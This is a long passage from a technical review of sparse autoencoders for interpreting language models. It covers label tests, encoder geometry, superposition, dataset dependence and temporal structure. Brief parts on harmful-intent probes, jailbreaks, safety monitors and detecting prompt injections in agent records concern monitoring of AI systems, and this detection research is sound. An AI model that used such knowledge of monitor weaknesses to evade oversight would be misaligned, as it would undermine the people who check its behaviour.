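Checks on labels vary in how much they cover. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), the instructions for judging latents describe the strongest activation in each passage as "the primary evidence". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a language model use the label to predict how strongly a latent responds to documents from every band of activation, including documents that leave it inactive. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for writing and testing the labels. It also adds harder negatives, which are passages that activate a latent with a similar direction but not the one being tested.

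Each failure calls for its own test:

| Failure | Test before use |
|---|---|
| The label fits only strong activations | Predict activity from the label on new passages from every band of strength |
| The label fits one dataset | Collect the top examples again from several unrelated sources |
| The latent is silent where the label applies | Write new texts that fit the label or resemble the examples, and count how many activate the latent |
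| The label is too broad | Add inactive passages that activate a similar latent |
| The label names a purpose, but the latent follows vocabulary | Use the same words without that purpose, and the purpose without those words |
| The label does not describe the effect | Amplify the latent and check whether the output matches the label |
| The simplified copy fits only familiar data | Compare its predictions with the original's on systematically different inputs, separately for each type of prediction |

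In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), the vocabulary test showed that an apparent "reasoning" latent was as active on descriptions of objects or artwork as on worked solutions when both used the same technical words.

Researchers can test a simplified copy of a network without human labels by comparing its predictions with the original's. Choosing inputs that expose the differences is difficult. A copy with one-hot attention matched the original on new bracket patterns, both short and long, and differed only when the brackets were nested more deeply.

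## Sparse autoencoders: the assumed shape and combination of concepts

A latent can mislead even when its label accurately describes the examples, because an SAE's design and training limit which concepts a latent can represent. SAEs rely on the assumptions that each concept occupies a region of activation space with a particular shape and that concepts will occur together in use as they did in the SAE's training data.

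### From an activation to a code

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into latents f, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

f = σ(z)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. Each column of W_dec is the dictionary entry for one latent, and σ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. Training minimises the average of

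loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

over a large collection of activations. The first part is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty on active latents, and λ sets its weight. The common designs differ in σ and S. The table shows what each does to z = (0.2, 1.5, 0.9, −0.4):

| Encoder | Rule | Latents | Penalty S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Set negative values to zero | (0.2, 1.5, 0.9, 0) | Sum of the latents |
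| JumpReLU | Set values below a learned threshold to zero (here 0.5) | (0, 1.5, 0.9, 0) | Number of active latents |
| TopK | Keep the k largest positive values (here k = 1) | (0, 1.5, 0, 0) | None |

Penalizing the sum of the latents' values makes active latents too weak. Suppose a single latent with a dictionary entry of length 1 should have the value a, and the SAE gives it the value f. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 3 and λ = 1, the SAE returns 2.5. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) calls this shrinkage. Penalizing the number of active latents instead avoids shrinkage, because that penalty does not depend on their values.

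### Where a latent can be active

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that the choice of encoder also determines the shape of a latent's receptive field, the set of activations that make it active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active wherever w · x + b exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

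Suppose an activation x is a single number, −3 for cold, 0 for mild and 3 for hot. A latent that computes ReLU(wx + b) is active on mild only if b > 0. To be inactive on cold and hot, it would need −3w + b ≤ 0 and 3w + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives 2b ≤ 0, a contradiction, so any latent that is active on mild is also active on cold or hot. If it is active on mild and hot but not cold, its strongest activations are on hot, and a labeller who looks only at those will call it "hot".

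TopK can handle this case because it keeps only the k latents with the largest values. Suppose k is 1 and three latents have the values −x, 1 and x before selection. The first is active on cold, the second on mild and the third on hot. More generally, TopK can separate concepts that lie in different directions. But it allows the same number of active latents on every input, whether a concept varies in two dimensions or 30, so it assumes that all concepts vary in equally many dimensions.

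### Tests with known shapes

Hindupur and colleagues first tested these predictions on artificial data in which each cluster of points stood for a concept. They used F1 to score how well each latent matched a cluster, with 1 being a perfect match. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK did rather poorly on both.

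One experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other SAE designs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them. A TopK SAE with k = 32 would therefore reconstruct the two highest-dimensional clusters badly, and its average error would not show which concepts it had failed on.

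The researchers also trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned an artificial grammar, and on DINOv2, an image model, using pictures from ten classes. On the grammar, ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched parts of speech less well than the latents of SpaDE, their own design, and SpaDE's best latents matched perfectly. SpaDE also had the best-matching latents for all ten image classes.

SpaDE replaces the linear part of the encoder with distances. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the encoder computes

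f = sparsemax(−λ · squared distance from x to each prototype)

where λ is now a scaling factor. Sparsemax finds the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, which usually sets many of them to zero. With prototypes at −3, 0 and 3 and λ = 1, mild gets the code (0, 1, 0), and a point at 1.5, halfway between mild and hot, gets (0, 0.5, 0.5). The number of active latents can vary with the input, and a latent can be active in a small region around its prototype.

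This design assumes that distance separates concepts. In the same example, an activation of 100 gets the code (0, 0, 1), the same as hot. The reconstruction would be far from 100, but the latents alone don't show that the activation is unusual.

The results are good evidence that the encoder affects which concepts an SAE can find. They are weaker evidence for SpaDE as a general replacement, because Hindupur and colleagues designed it for the two properties they tested and used only concepts that exclude one another. In real text, concepts can occur together, as in a sarcastic French sentence about medicine. The researchers present SpaDE as an example of designing an SAE for a known geometry and do not claim that it is the best SAE.

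Several ReLU latents together can isolate some concepts that no single latent can. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact conditions in terms of convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. For a finite set of examples, one latent can isolate a concept if the hull of the concept's examples does not overlap the hull of all the other examples. A group of latents that must all be active can isolate it if the concept's hull contains no other examples. The concept "mild" meets the second condition, since one latent can be active above −1.5 and another below 1.5. A concept that forms a ring around another concept fails the second condition, so no number of latents combined this way can isolate it.

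In Zhang and colleagues' tests, combining seven ReLU latents raised the F1 for a surrounded cluster from 0.405 to 0.887. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, combining five latents raised it from 0.446 to 0.768. But for 12 of 15 concepts, the best result from either design came from a single TopK latent.

### Curved concepts

Some concepts form a continuous range instead of a cluster. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that varied mainly in one of these concepts, such as day, colour, temperature or year. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, with the days of the week in a ring. Moving an activation gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape seems to affect the model's behaviour and not just be an artefact of the plot.

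An SAE can reconstruct such a shape in several ways:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the shape, and their strengths show the position. A ring lies in a plane, so a few directions are enough.
- **Shattering.** Separate latents cover separate stretches, such as one for each day.
- **Dilution.** Many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

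On artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. Using fewer led to shattering, and using more led to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues also tested five SAE designs on Llama, keeping only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. These SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct a shape than the shape had dimensions. In most of them, some latents for calendar years were active on every tenth year, and others carried information about the decade.

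A good reconstruction score therefore does not show that any single latent or small group of latents represents the concept. Someone who inspected a latent active on 1987, 1997 and 2007 could describe it correctly and still not learn that the model arranges years along a curve. Changing that latent alone could also push the activation off the curve, to a point that does not correspond to any year.

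Bhalla and colleagues can partly recover the shapes by grouping latents that tend to be active together or are rarely active together. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. They call the method a workaround because latents with several roles blur the groups.

They also suggest that curved concepts explain why SAEs trained on the same activations often have different dictionaries, since several sets of latents can describe one curve equally well. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) instead traces the instability to properties of the SAE itself. Small changes to a TopK SAE and its training made the dictionary more stable and reduced the reconstruction error. The two explanations are compatible. But curvature cannot explain every failure,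 since most SAE designs also missed nearly all the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test.

### Linearly encoded is not linearly recoverable

An SAE may be unable to recover concepts even when each one is a simple direction. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which is possible if only a few are active at once. The activation is then y = Wz, where z lists the strength of each concept and each column of W is a concept's direction. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that researchers often confuse the claim that a model encodes concepts linearly in this way with the stronger claim that a linear tool can recover them.

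Suppose three concepts share two dimensions. Their directions are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−2, 1) for C, and each is either fully present or absent:

| Concepts present | Activation | Is A present? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 1) | yes |
| B and C | (−2, 2) | no |
| A and C | (−1, 1) | yes |
| B alone | (0, 1) | no |

The point for B alone lies halfway between two points where A is present, so no straight line can separate "A present" from "A absent", and no linear probe can detect A on all four inputs. A lookup table would still identify A every time, because all eight possible combinations give different activations.

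*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes the same distinction between features in superposition that a linear decoder can recover and those that need a nonlinear one.

Linear recovery also needs more dimensions than nonlinear recovery. Let n be the number of concepts and k the number active at once. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that nonlinear methods need about k · ln(n/k) dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear methods need about (k² / ln k) · ln(n/k), which grows almost with the square of k.

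Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at a time, requires about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. Activations in a typical transformer have about 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear. Both figures leave out constant factors that the theory does not fix. In the researchers' simulations, recovery began to work at about twice the number of dimensions given by the nonlinear formula, which would be about 1,840 here, still well under 4,096. The linear figure is less certain, because a constant of 0.2 would lower it to 4,000, just under the dimensions available.

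*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* also implies that adding a constant and a simple nonlinear function to a linear probe hardly increases the number of features a model can store. A ReLU latent in an SAE is a probe of this kind, so the encoder's nonlinearity alone does not give the SAE the advantage of a proper nonlinear search.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

In the example with A, B and C, suppose the training data contain only "A and B" and "B and C". A probe for A with its boundary midway between these two points computes 3x₁ − x₂ + 3, which is 5 for "A and B" and −5 for "B and C". For the new combination "A and C", the result is −1, so the probe classifies A as absent.

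An SAE can fail on the same input in a way that is even harder to notice. The sparsest dictionary for these training data has one latent for "A and B", in direction (1, 1), and one for "B and C", in direction (−1, 1). Each training input then needs only one active latent, instead of the two it would need if each concept had its own. The new activation is (−1, 1), half of the (−2, 2) that B and C produce together, so the "B and C" latent activates at half strength. This description wrongly includes B and omits A, but the reconstruction error is zero.

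Using fewer active latents can also leave a latent inactive where its concept is present. Every word that begins with "st" also begins with "s", so an SAE can use one latent for both facts and leave the "s" latent inactive. Researchers call this feature absorption. In one TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that the "s" latent missed 682 tokens that begin with the letter. A latent for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them, but it was also active on tokens such as "estanding", which does not begin with "s". They therefore attribute absorption more to overlap between the SAE's own concepts than to a strict hierarchy. In TopK SAEs, the "s" latent usually had a positive value on the tokens it missed, but enough other latents ranked higher to keep it inactive.

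Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested new combinations of concepts, using artificial activations in which the concepts were known. Each active concept had a strength between 0 and 1, and the task was to tell whether the strength of concept 1 exceeded 0.5. During training, concept 1 occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list. In the test, it occurred only with concepts from the second half, which had appeared in training but never together with concept 1.

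An SAE computes its latents in a single pass, using an encoder fitted to the training data. The researchers compared this with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best code h for each input separately by minimising

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in h)

It starts with every entry of h at zero. It then repeatedly adjusts all the entries to reduce the reconstruction error, shrinks them towards zero and sets the smallest to zero. The result depends on the input and the dictionary W, but not on which combinations were common in training.

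With the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. Its codes also correlated strongly with the true concepts, although the paper reports the lowest correlation as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. The test was therefore solvable, and superposition itself did not cause the failures.

In practice, nobody knows the true dictionary, so the researchers also learned one with a classical method that alternates between finding codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary. With up to 500 concepts, this method reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. The SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size. With 100 concepts, they remained behind the probe no matter how many training examples they had, while the classical method recovered the concepts almost perfectly from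 1,000 examples.

To find out which part of the SAE was at fault, the researchers kept its dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The codes hardly improved, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong and a better encoder could not correct them. The dictionary was therefore the main limitation, though the encoder was also imperfect.

The paper's title recommends sparse coding over probing, but the results support this only for small problems. With 5,000 concepts, the classical method's dictionary was also poor, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 to the true directions. The linear probe was more accurate on large problems, though it also benefits from labels, which the dictionary methods use only for the final classification.

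On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8% on eight text classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. These tests used familiar kinds of text. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so nobody has measured how often real SAEs fail on withheld combinations.

There is also some evidence that SAEs can describe things absent from their training data. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of images that included no tench, and combinations of the learned latents still partly detected tench. However, this experiment tested a new concept rather than a new combination of concepts, and a user would need labelled pictures of tench to find the right latents.

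### Concepts that are rare in the training data

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training uses them where they most reduce the average loss. Leaving out a concept that has strength s on a fraction p of tokens adds roughly p · s² to that loss. A concept with strength 10 on one token in 100,000 adds 0.001, and a concept with strength 1 on one token in 100 adds 0.01. If there is only one latent for the two, training tends to assign it to the weaker but more common concept. If the rare concept later appears on one token in 500, leaving it out adds 0.2.

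O'Neill and colleagues cite the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all the London boroughs, although an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, measured the effect for refusals. They trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings and 400 million tokens each. One used web text and the other used conversations with chatbots. The table shows how much of the variance each SAE explained:

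| Training text | Tested on conversations | Tested on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The web-text SAE lost about six percentage points on conversations, but it was much worse than the conversation SAE at representing refusal. The researchers computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. A single latent from the conversation SAE approximated this direction at least as well as 32 latents from the web-text SAE. The top two latents in the conversation SAE were active at the end of harmful requests. One of the top three in the web-text SAE was active on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry.

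The choice of training text mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on conversations, using activations from the base model (before chat training), reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on web text using activations from the chat model. The study covers one small model, one older SAE design and one SAE per dataset.

### Probes built from latents

If latents matched a model's concepts, a probe that used only a few latents might generalise better than an ordinary probe, because it would have fewer accidental cues to fit. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with probes that detected harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Their unfamiliar test set came from other collections and included new jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards, and harmless requests about harmful text, such as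 asking for the text in capitals.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar ones. A developer who checked only the familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE preserved the information the probe needed.

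The linear probe's near-perfect performance contrasts with the failures Wang and colleagues found on harmful prompts. One likely reason is that the DeepMind team used SAE latents to find and remove misleading cues in its data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The linear probe also benefited from this cleaning, so the comparison may understate the value of SAEs.

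Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments do not test how well an SAE decomposes activations. Even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better, because the useful classification rule might depend on many concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a gap this large suggests either that harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or that the SAE missed it. Marks's objection is convincing for probes restricted to a few latents, but it does not explain the drop in performance on reconstructions, where the probe had no such restriction.

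Most other comparisons are also unfavourable to SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs with scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels and covariate shift, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.

An SAE may also contain a useful latent that the user fails to select. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable. They chose latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions, then tested them on yes/no questions, equations with missing variables and questions about celebrities. On SQuAD, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%.

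Latents and probes both transferred unevenly. Both did well on the equations. A few of the chosen latents also did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly, but the latents did badly on the yes/no questions. At an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked for the yes/no questions, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them. Using more latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

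Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search can fail even when good latents exist. The deception probes of Yoo and Skapars had a similar problem, since useful directions were available but ordinary fitting produced others. The label "answerable", like "deception", may cover several concepts.

SAEs have done better in image models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on SAE latents generalised better to unfamiliar images than classifiers built on the original embeddings, except with a ResNet. The advantage disappeared for SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty, so sparsity seems to have contributed to it.

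### Training an SAE for one domain

To address these failures, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on a narrower domain. They trained JumpReLU SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance than general SAEs of the same size. A linear model could also predict less of their remaining error, which suggests that the medical SAEs missed fewer simple features. Some of their latents represented specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also cite medicine and pathology as areas where SAEs have been more stable.

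Part of this advantage is expected, since Kissane and colleagues found that each of their SAEs did better on its own kind of text. Training an SAE on a single domain still assumes that inputs resemble the training data, and makes that assumption easier to violate. A medical SAE applied to a legal question would still return a sparse code, made up of the closest medical latents.

Specialised training therefore suits uses where the developer controls the inputs, such as analysing a fixed set of clinical notes, but a safety monitor has to handle whatever users send. For monitoring, Kissane and colleagues suggest either training very large SAEs on diverse text or finding ways to adapt an existing SAE to a new domain with little compute. The second approach has limits, since adapting the SAE to conversations in DeepMind's experiments still left about half the gap.

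## Sparse autoencoders: the assumption that tokens are independent and alike

The SAE designs described so far encode each token's activation separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that training such an SAE amounts to assuming that the codes of different tokens are independent and equally sparse. Language model activations violate both assumptions.

### From a sum of losses to a prior

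A prior is a probability distribution over the possible answers before anyone looks at the data. Here the possible answers are codes. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a code by its likelihood, which measures how well the code explains the activation. Finding the most probable code therefore means minimising

−log(likelihood) − log(prior)

The training loss of an SAE has the same form. For a text of T tokens with activations xₜ and codes fₜ, and leaving out constants, it is

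Σₜ ‖xₜ − W_dec fₜ‖² + λ Σₜ S(fₜ)

The reconstruction error corresponds to the first term and the sparsity penalty to the second. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum of penalties into a product:

P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λS(f₁)) × … × exp(−λS(f_T))

Each factor in this prior depends on only one token, so the codes are independent across tokens. All the factors have the same form, so the codes also follow the same distribution at every position.

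Suppose S counts the active latents, λ is 1, and two neighbouring tokens have two active latents each. Each token's code has a prior weight of e⁻² ≈ 0.135, and the pair has a weight of 0.135² ≈ 0.018. The pair's weight is the same whether the second token repeats the first token's latents or uses two new ones. Shuffling a whole document's activations would not change the loss either.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they limit each token separately to k active latents, and Lubana and colleagues derive the same kind of prior from this limit. They also derive it for BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents per token over a batch. "Equally sparse" therefore means that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at every position, though the number itself can vary between tokens.

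A sequence of independent, identically distributed codes is stationary, meaning its statistics do not depend on position. But a stationary sequence is not always independent. For example, daily temperatures can be stationary even if each tends to be close to the previous day's, so independence and stationarity need separate tests.

### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues tested both properties on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first estimated the intrinsic dimension at each position, which is roughly the number of directions in which activations vary there. They took activations at the same position in many different texts, scaled them to length 1, and computed

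dimension = 1 / average of (x · x′)²

over all pairs x and x′. If the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average is 1/k and the formula gives k.

The intrinsic dimension rose steadily with position. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the positions within each text to build a stationary surrogate, which has the same activations but no meaningful order. Its intrinsic dimension stayed nearly constant. Describing later tokens therefore seems to take more concepts, whereas under the prior, the expected number is the same at every position.

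They then measured autocorrelation, here the cosine similarity between an activation and the one 5 to 20 tokens earlier. It differed noticeably between early and late positions. The surrogate for this test replaced each similarity with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. This makes it constant across positions by construction, so it illustrates what a stationary sequence would look like but provides no independent evidence.

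The researchers tested independence by measuring how much of an activation's variance they could reproduce with a weighted sum of the preceding activations. With 500 preceding tokens, the share was as high as 80%. Some of this is due simply to the number of tokens. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would reproduce about 22% of variance spread evenly across them. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which would raise the share that unrelated text can explain. Even so, 80% is hard to explain if tokens are independent.

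### Similar activations, different latents

Lubana and colleagues also prove a condition under which an SAE must switch support, meaning that it uses different sets of latents for nearby activations. Suppose the activations around a point vary in m independent ways, but only K latents are active for each activation, with K smaller than m. A fixed set of K latents can reproduce variation in at most K independent ways, so if the reconstruction error is low everywhere around the point, the SAE must be using different sets of latents for different activations there.

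As an example, take activations with two numbers that can vary in both length and angle, so m is 2. An SAE has dictionary entries of length 1 at 0°, 10°, 20° and so on, and keeps only the latent with the largest value, so K is 1. The table shows three activations of length 1:

| Angle of the activation | Active latent | Value of the latent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9° | 0° | 0.996 | 0.007 |
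| 5.1° | 10° | 0.996 | 0.007 |
| 14.9° | 10° | 0.996 | 0.007 |

The first two activations are almost identical, but their codes have no latent in common. The second and third are about 49 times as far apart but have exactly the same code. All three have the same reconstruction error, which is less than 1% of the squared length. An SAE's usual quality score averages this error over separate tokens, so it doesn't show that the codes have lost the order of the activations. To detect this, a user would have to compare the similarity of the codes with the similarity of the activations.

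With two active latents, the SAE could represent every activation between 0° and 90° by combining the entries at 0° and 90°, and the code would change gradually. But having enough latents doesn't guarantee that it will. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that ReLU SAEs trained on points around a circle can slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a smaller stretch.

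The theorem implies less about language models than the example might suggest. It concerns the number of ways in which activations vary around one point, while the measured intrinsic dimension covers all the activations at one position in a text. The intrinsic dimension can be much larger, as with a curve that winds through many dimensions but has only one direction of travel at each point. The rise in intrinsic dimension therefore does not establish that SAEs have few enough active latents for the theorem to apply. A switch between latents can also be harmless. In a ReLU SAE, one latent can fade to zero before another becomes active, so the set of active latents changes while the code hardly does. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs can produce the abrupt jump in the table.

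### Garden-path sentences, stories and dialogue

To find out what SAEs miss in practice, Lubana and colleagues compared them with their own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a novel part, and produces a code for each. A user would have no reason to prefer either method by the usual score, the share of variance explained. On Gemma-2-2B's activations, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 73% of the variance for stories, 79% for web text and 75% for code, and a BatchTopK SAE explained 72%, 79% and 75%.

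The first comparison used garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb and "the old" is its subject. Grouping the words by the similarity of their SAE codes suggested the misleading reading, while the predictable codes gave the correct one. Across 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat", the similarities between SAE codes for the subject, verb and object changed sharply with the type of sentence, while those between predictable codes barely changed.

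This comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it appears. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" cannot depend on "the boat". If the model favours the misleading reading at that point, a code that reflects this reading is accurate. The comparison would need to measure which reading the model favours at each word.

The results on stories are more convincing. In short children's stories, SAE codes grouped occurrences of the same word, such as "and", from unrelated parts of the plot. The researchers also had GPT-5 write 50 stories with sudden changes of event and label the events. Two tokens from the same event generally had dissimilar SAE codes but much more similar predictable codes.

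Lubana and colleagues also divided the activations for a story into a slow-changing and a fast-changing part, each with about half of the signal's energy. They then measured how closely the similarities between tokens in each code matched those in each part, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| Code | Match with the slow part | Match with the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
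| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

SAEs match the fast part better, but they do not ignore the slow one.

For dialogue, the researchers plotted the codes of the first 350 tokens in each of 1,000 chatbot conversations in two dimensions. Only the predictable codes cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's, and they traced a smooth path through each conversation. On a measure of how much a path winds, the predictable codes scored about 2 and the SAEs 25 to 30. Part of this difference arises because the predictable code is a weighted average over earlier tokens, and averages tend to change slowly. Two-dimensional plots can also distort distances.

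In another experiment, the researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma a 500-token random walk over it. The model learned from this text alone which words were neighbours. The researchers then replaced the predictable code of the last token with that of another word. For four of the nine words, this shifted the model's predictions to that word's neighbours. The same edit with SAE codes had essentially no such effect.

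### What standard SAEs carry anyway

A prior matters most when the activation does not determine the code. In a transformer, attention has already copied information from earlier tokens into each activation. If every activation in a French passage contains a "French" direction, an accurate SAE can keep a "French" latent active throughout the passage, even though its loss never compares neighbouring tokens. The prior does not reward this persistence, but the two-token example shows that it does not penalise it either.

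Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured persistence in standard SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a latent had been active, they measured how strongly the model's later activations still pointed along its dictionary entry. The signal decayed much more slowly in real documents than in control texts made of sentences from different documents, and it was still above its baseline after 512 tokens. In their fitted curves, the signal at 64 tokens is about 26% of its strength at one token in real documents, compared with 2 to 3% in the control. This shows that latents correspond to directions that persist in the model, but not that the latents themselves stay active.

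In a second test, Luo and colleagues tried to improve an SAE's reconstruction of a token by adding the latents from earlier tokens, each with its own adjustable weight. Adding the latents from the previous token removed 0.6 to 0.9% of the remaining error in Pythia and about 0.4% in Gemma, while latents from unrelated documents removed none. The true context therefore contains some information the SAE missed, but this method could recover very little. A more flexible method might recover more, because this one lets each latent contribute only along its own direction.

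These figures are consistent with the finding that preceding tokens explain up to 80% of an activation's variance. The current activation already contains the part it shares with earlier tokens, so an SAE doesn't need to predict that part from them. The main problem with the independence assumption is probably that it makes slow-changing information hard to find in the SAE's code, not that the information is lost. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Lubana and colleagues write that the mismatch "casts doubt on" the ability of SAEs to reflect temporal structure. That wording fits this evidence better than a claim that SAEs cannot reflect it.

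### Three ways to change the assumption

Temporal Feature Analysis applies the independence assumption only to what is new at each token. An attention module computes the predictable code from earlier activations. A standard SAE then encodes the remainder, and only this novel code has to be sparse. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the novel parts of different tokens may not be independent either.

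The method takes a lot of compute, and the predictable part of its code is hard to interpret because it can have thousands of non-zero entries. Training was also unstable. In Llama, the novel part often dominated the code and left the predictable part useless until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. At a late layer, the predictable part no longer accounted for most of the code. Lubana and colleagues suggest that models discard context there to predict the next word, in which case the assumptions of standard SAEs may suit late layers.

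Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the usual encoder and change the loss. (The 2026 version of *Priors in Time* also calls its method a Temporal SAE, but the two are different.) They reserve 20% of the latents for high-level concepts and add a term that rewards these latents for being similar on adjacent tokens. For a token t in text i, one half of the term is

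−log [ exp(s(zₜⁱ, zₜ₋₁ⁱ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜⁱ, zₜ₋₁ʲ)) ]

where z is the high-level part of the code, s is cosine similarity, and j runs over all the texts in the batch. Suppose there are two texts. If the similarity is 0.9 to the previous token of the same text and 0.1 to that of the other text, the term is 0.37. If both similarities are 0.9, it is 0.69. The SAE therefore gains nothing by making the high-level latents the same everywhere.

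Probes that used these SAEs were better at recovering a text's topic and identifying which passage a token came from, with little or no loss on parts of speech. The share of variance explained fell by at most one percentage point. Other versions of the design had a clearer trade-off. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy on Pythia rose by 11 points for identifying the passage and fell by 10 for grammar.

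Some high-level latents also stayed active after the text moved to an unrelated subject. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model itself retains the old context and the SAE reveals it. If so, the latents are accurate, but a user who assumes they describe the current passage will be misled.

Persistent SAEs, the method proposed by Luo and colleagues, give every latent a memory of adjustable length. At each token, the encoder computes a sparse value a for the latent, and the decoder uses a running state h instead:

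hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here λ is a coefficient between 0 and 0.999 that is learned separately for each latent. With λ = 0, the state is the current value, as in a standard SAE. With λ = 0.9, the state takes about seven tokens to fall by half once the latent is inactive. Most latents ended up with short memories. In Pythia, 95% had coefficients of about 0.44 or less, so their state falls below 4% of its last active value within four inactive tokens.

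The slowest 1% of latents tracked the subject of a text well. Luo and colleagues also tested them on records of AI agents that had read a document containing a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in the material an agent processes). They trained probes at the end of the document and applied them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on standard SAEs and on fast latents did best at first but fell towards chance, while those on slow latents kept a clearer signal.

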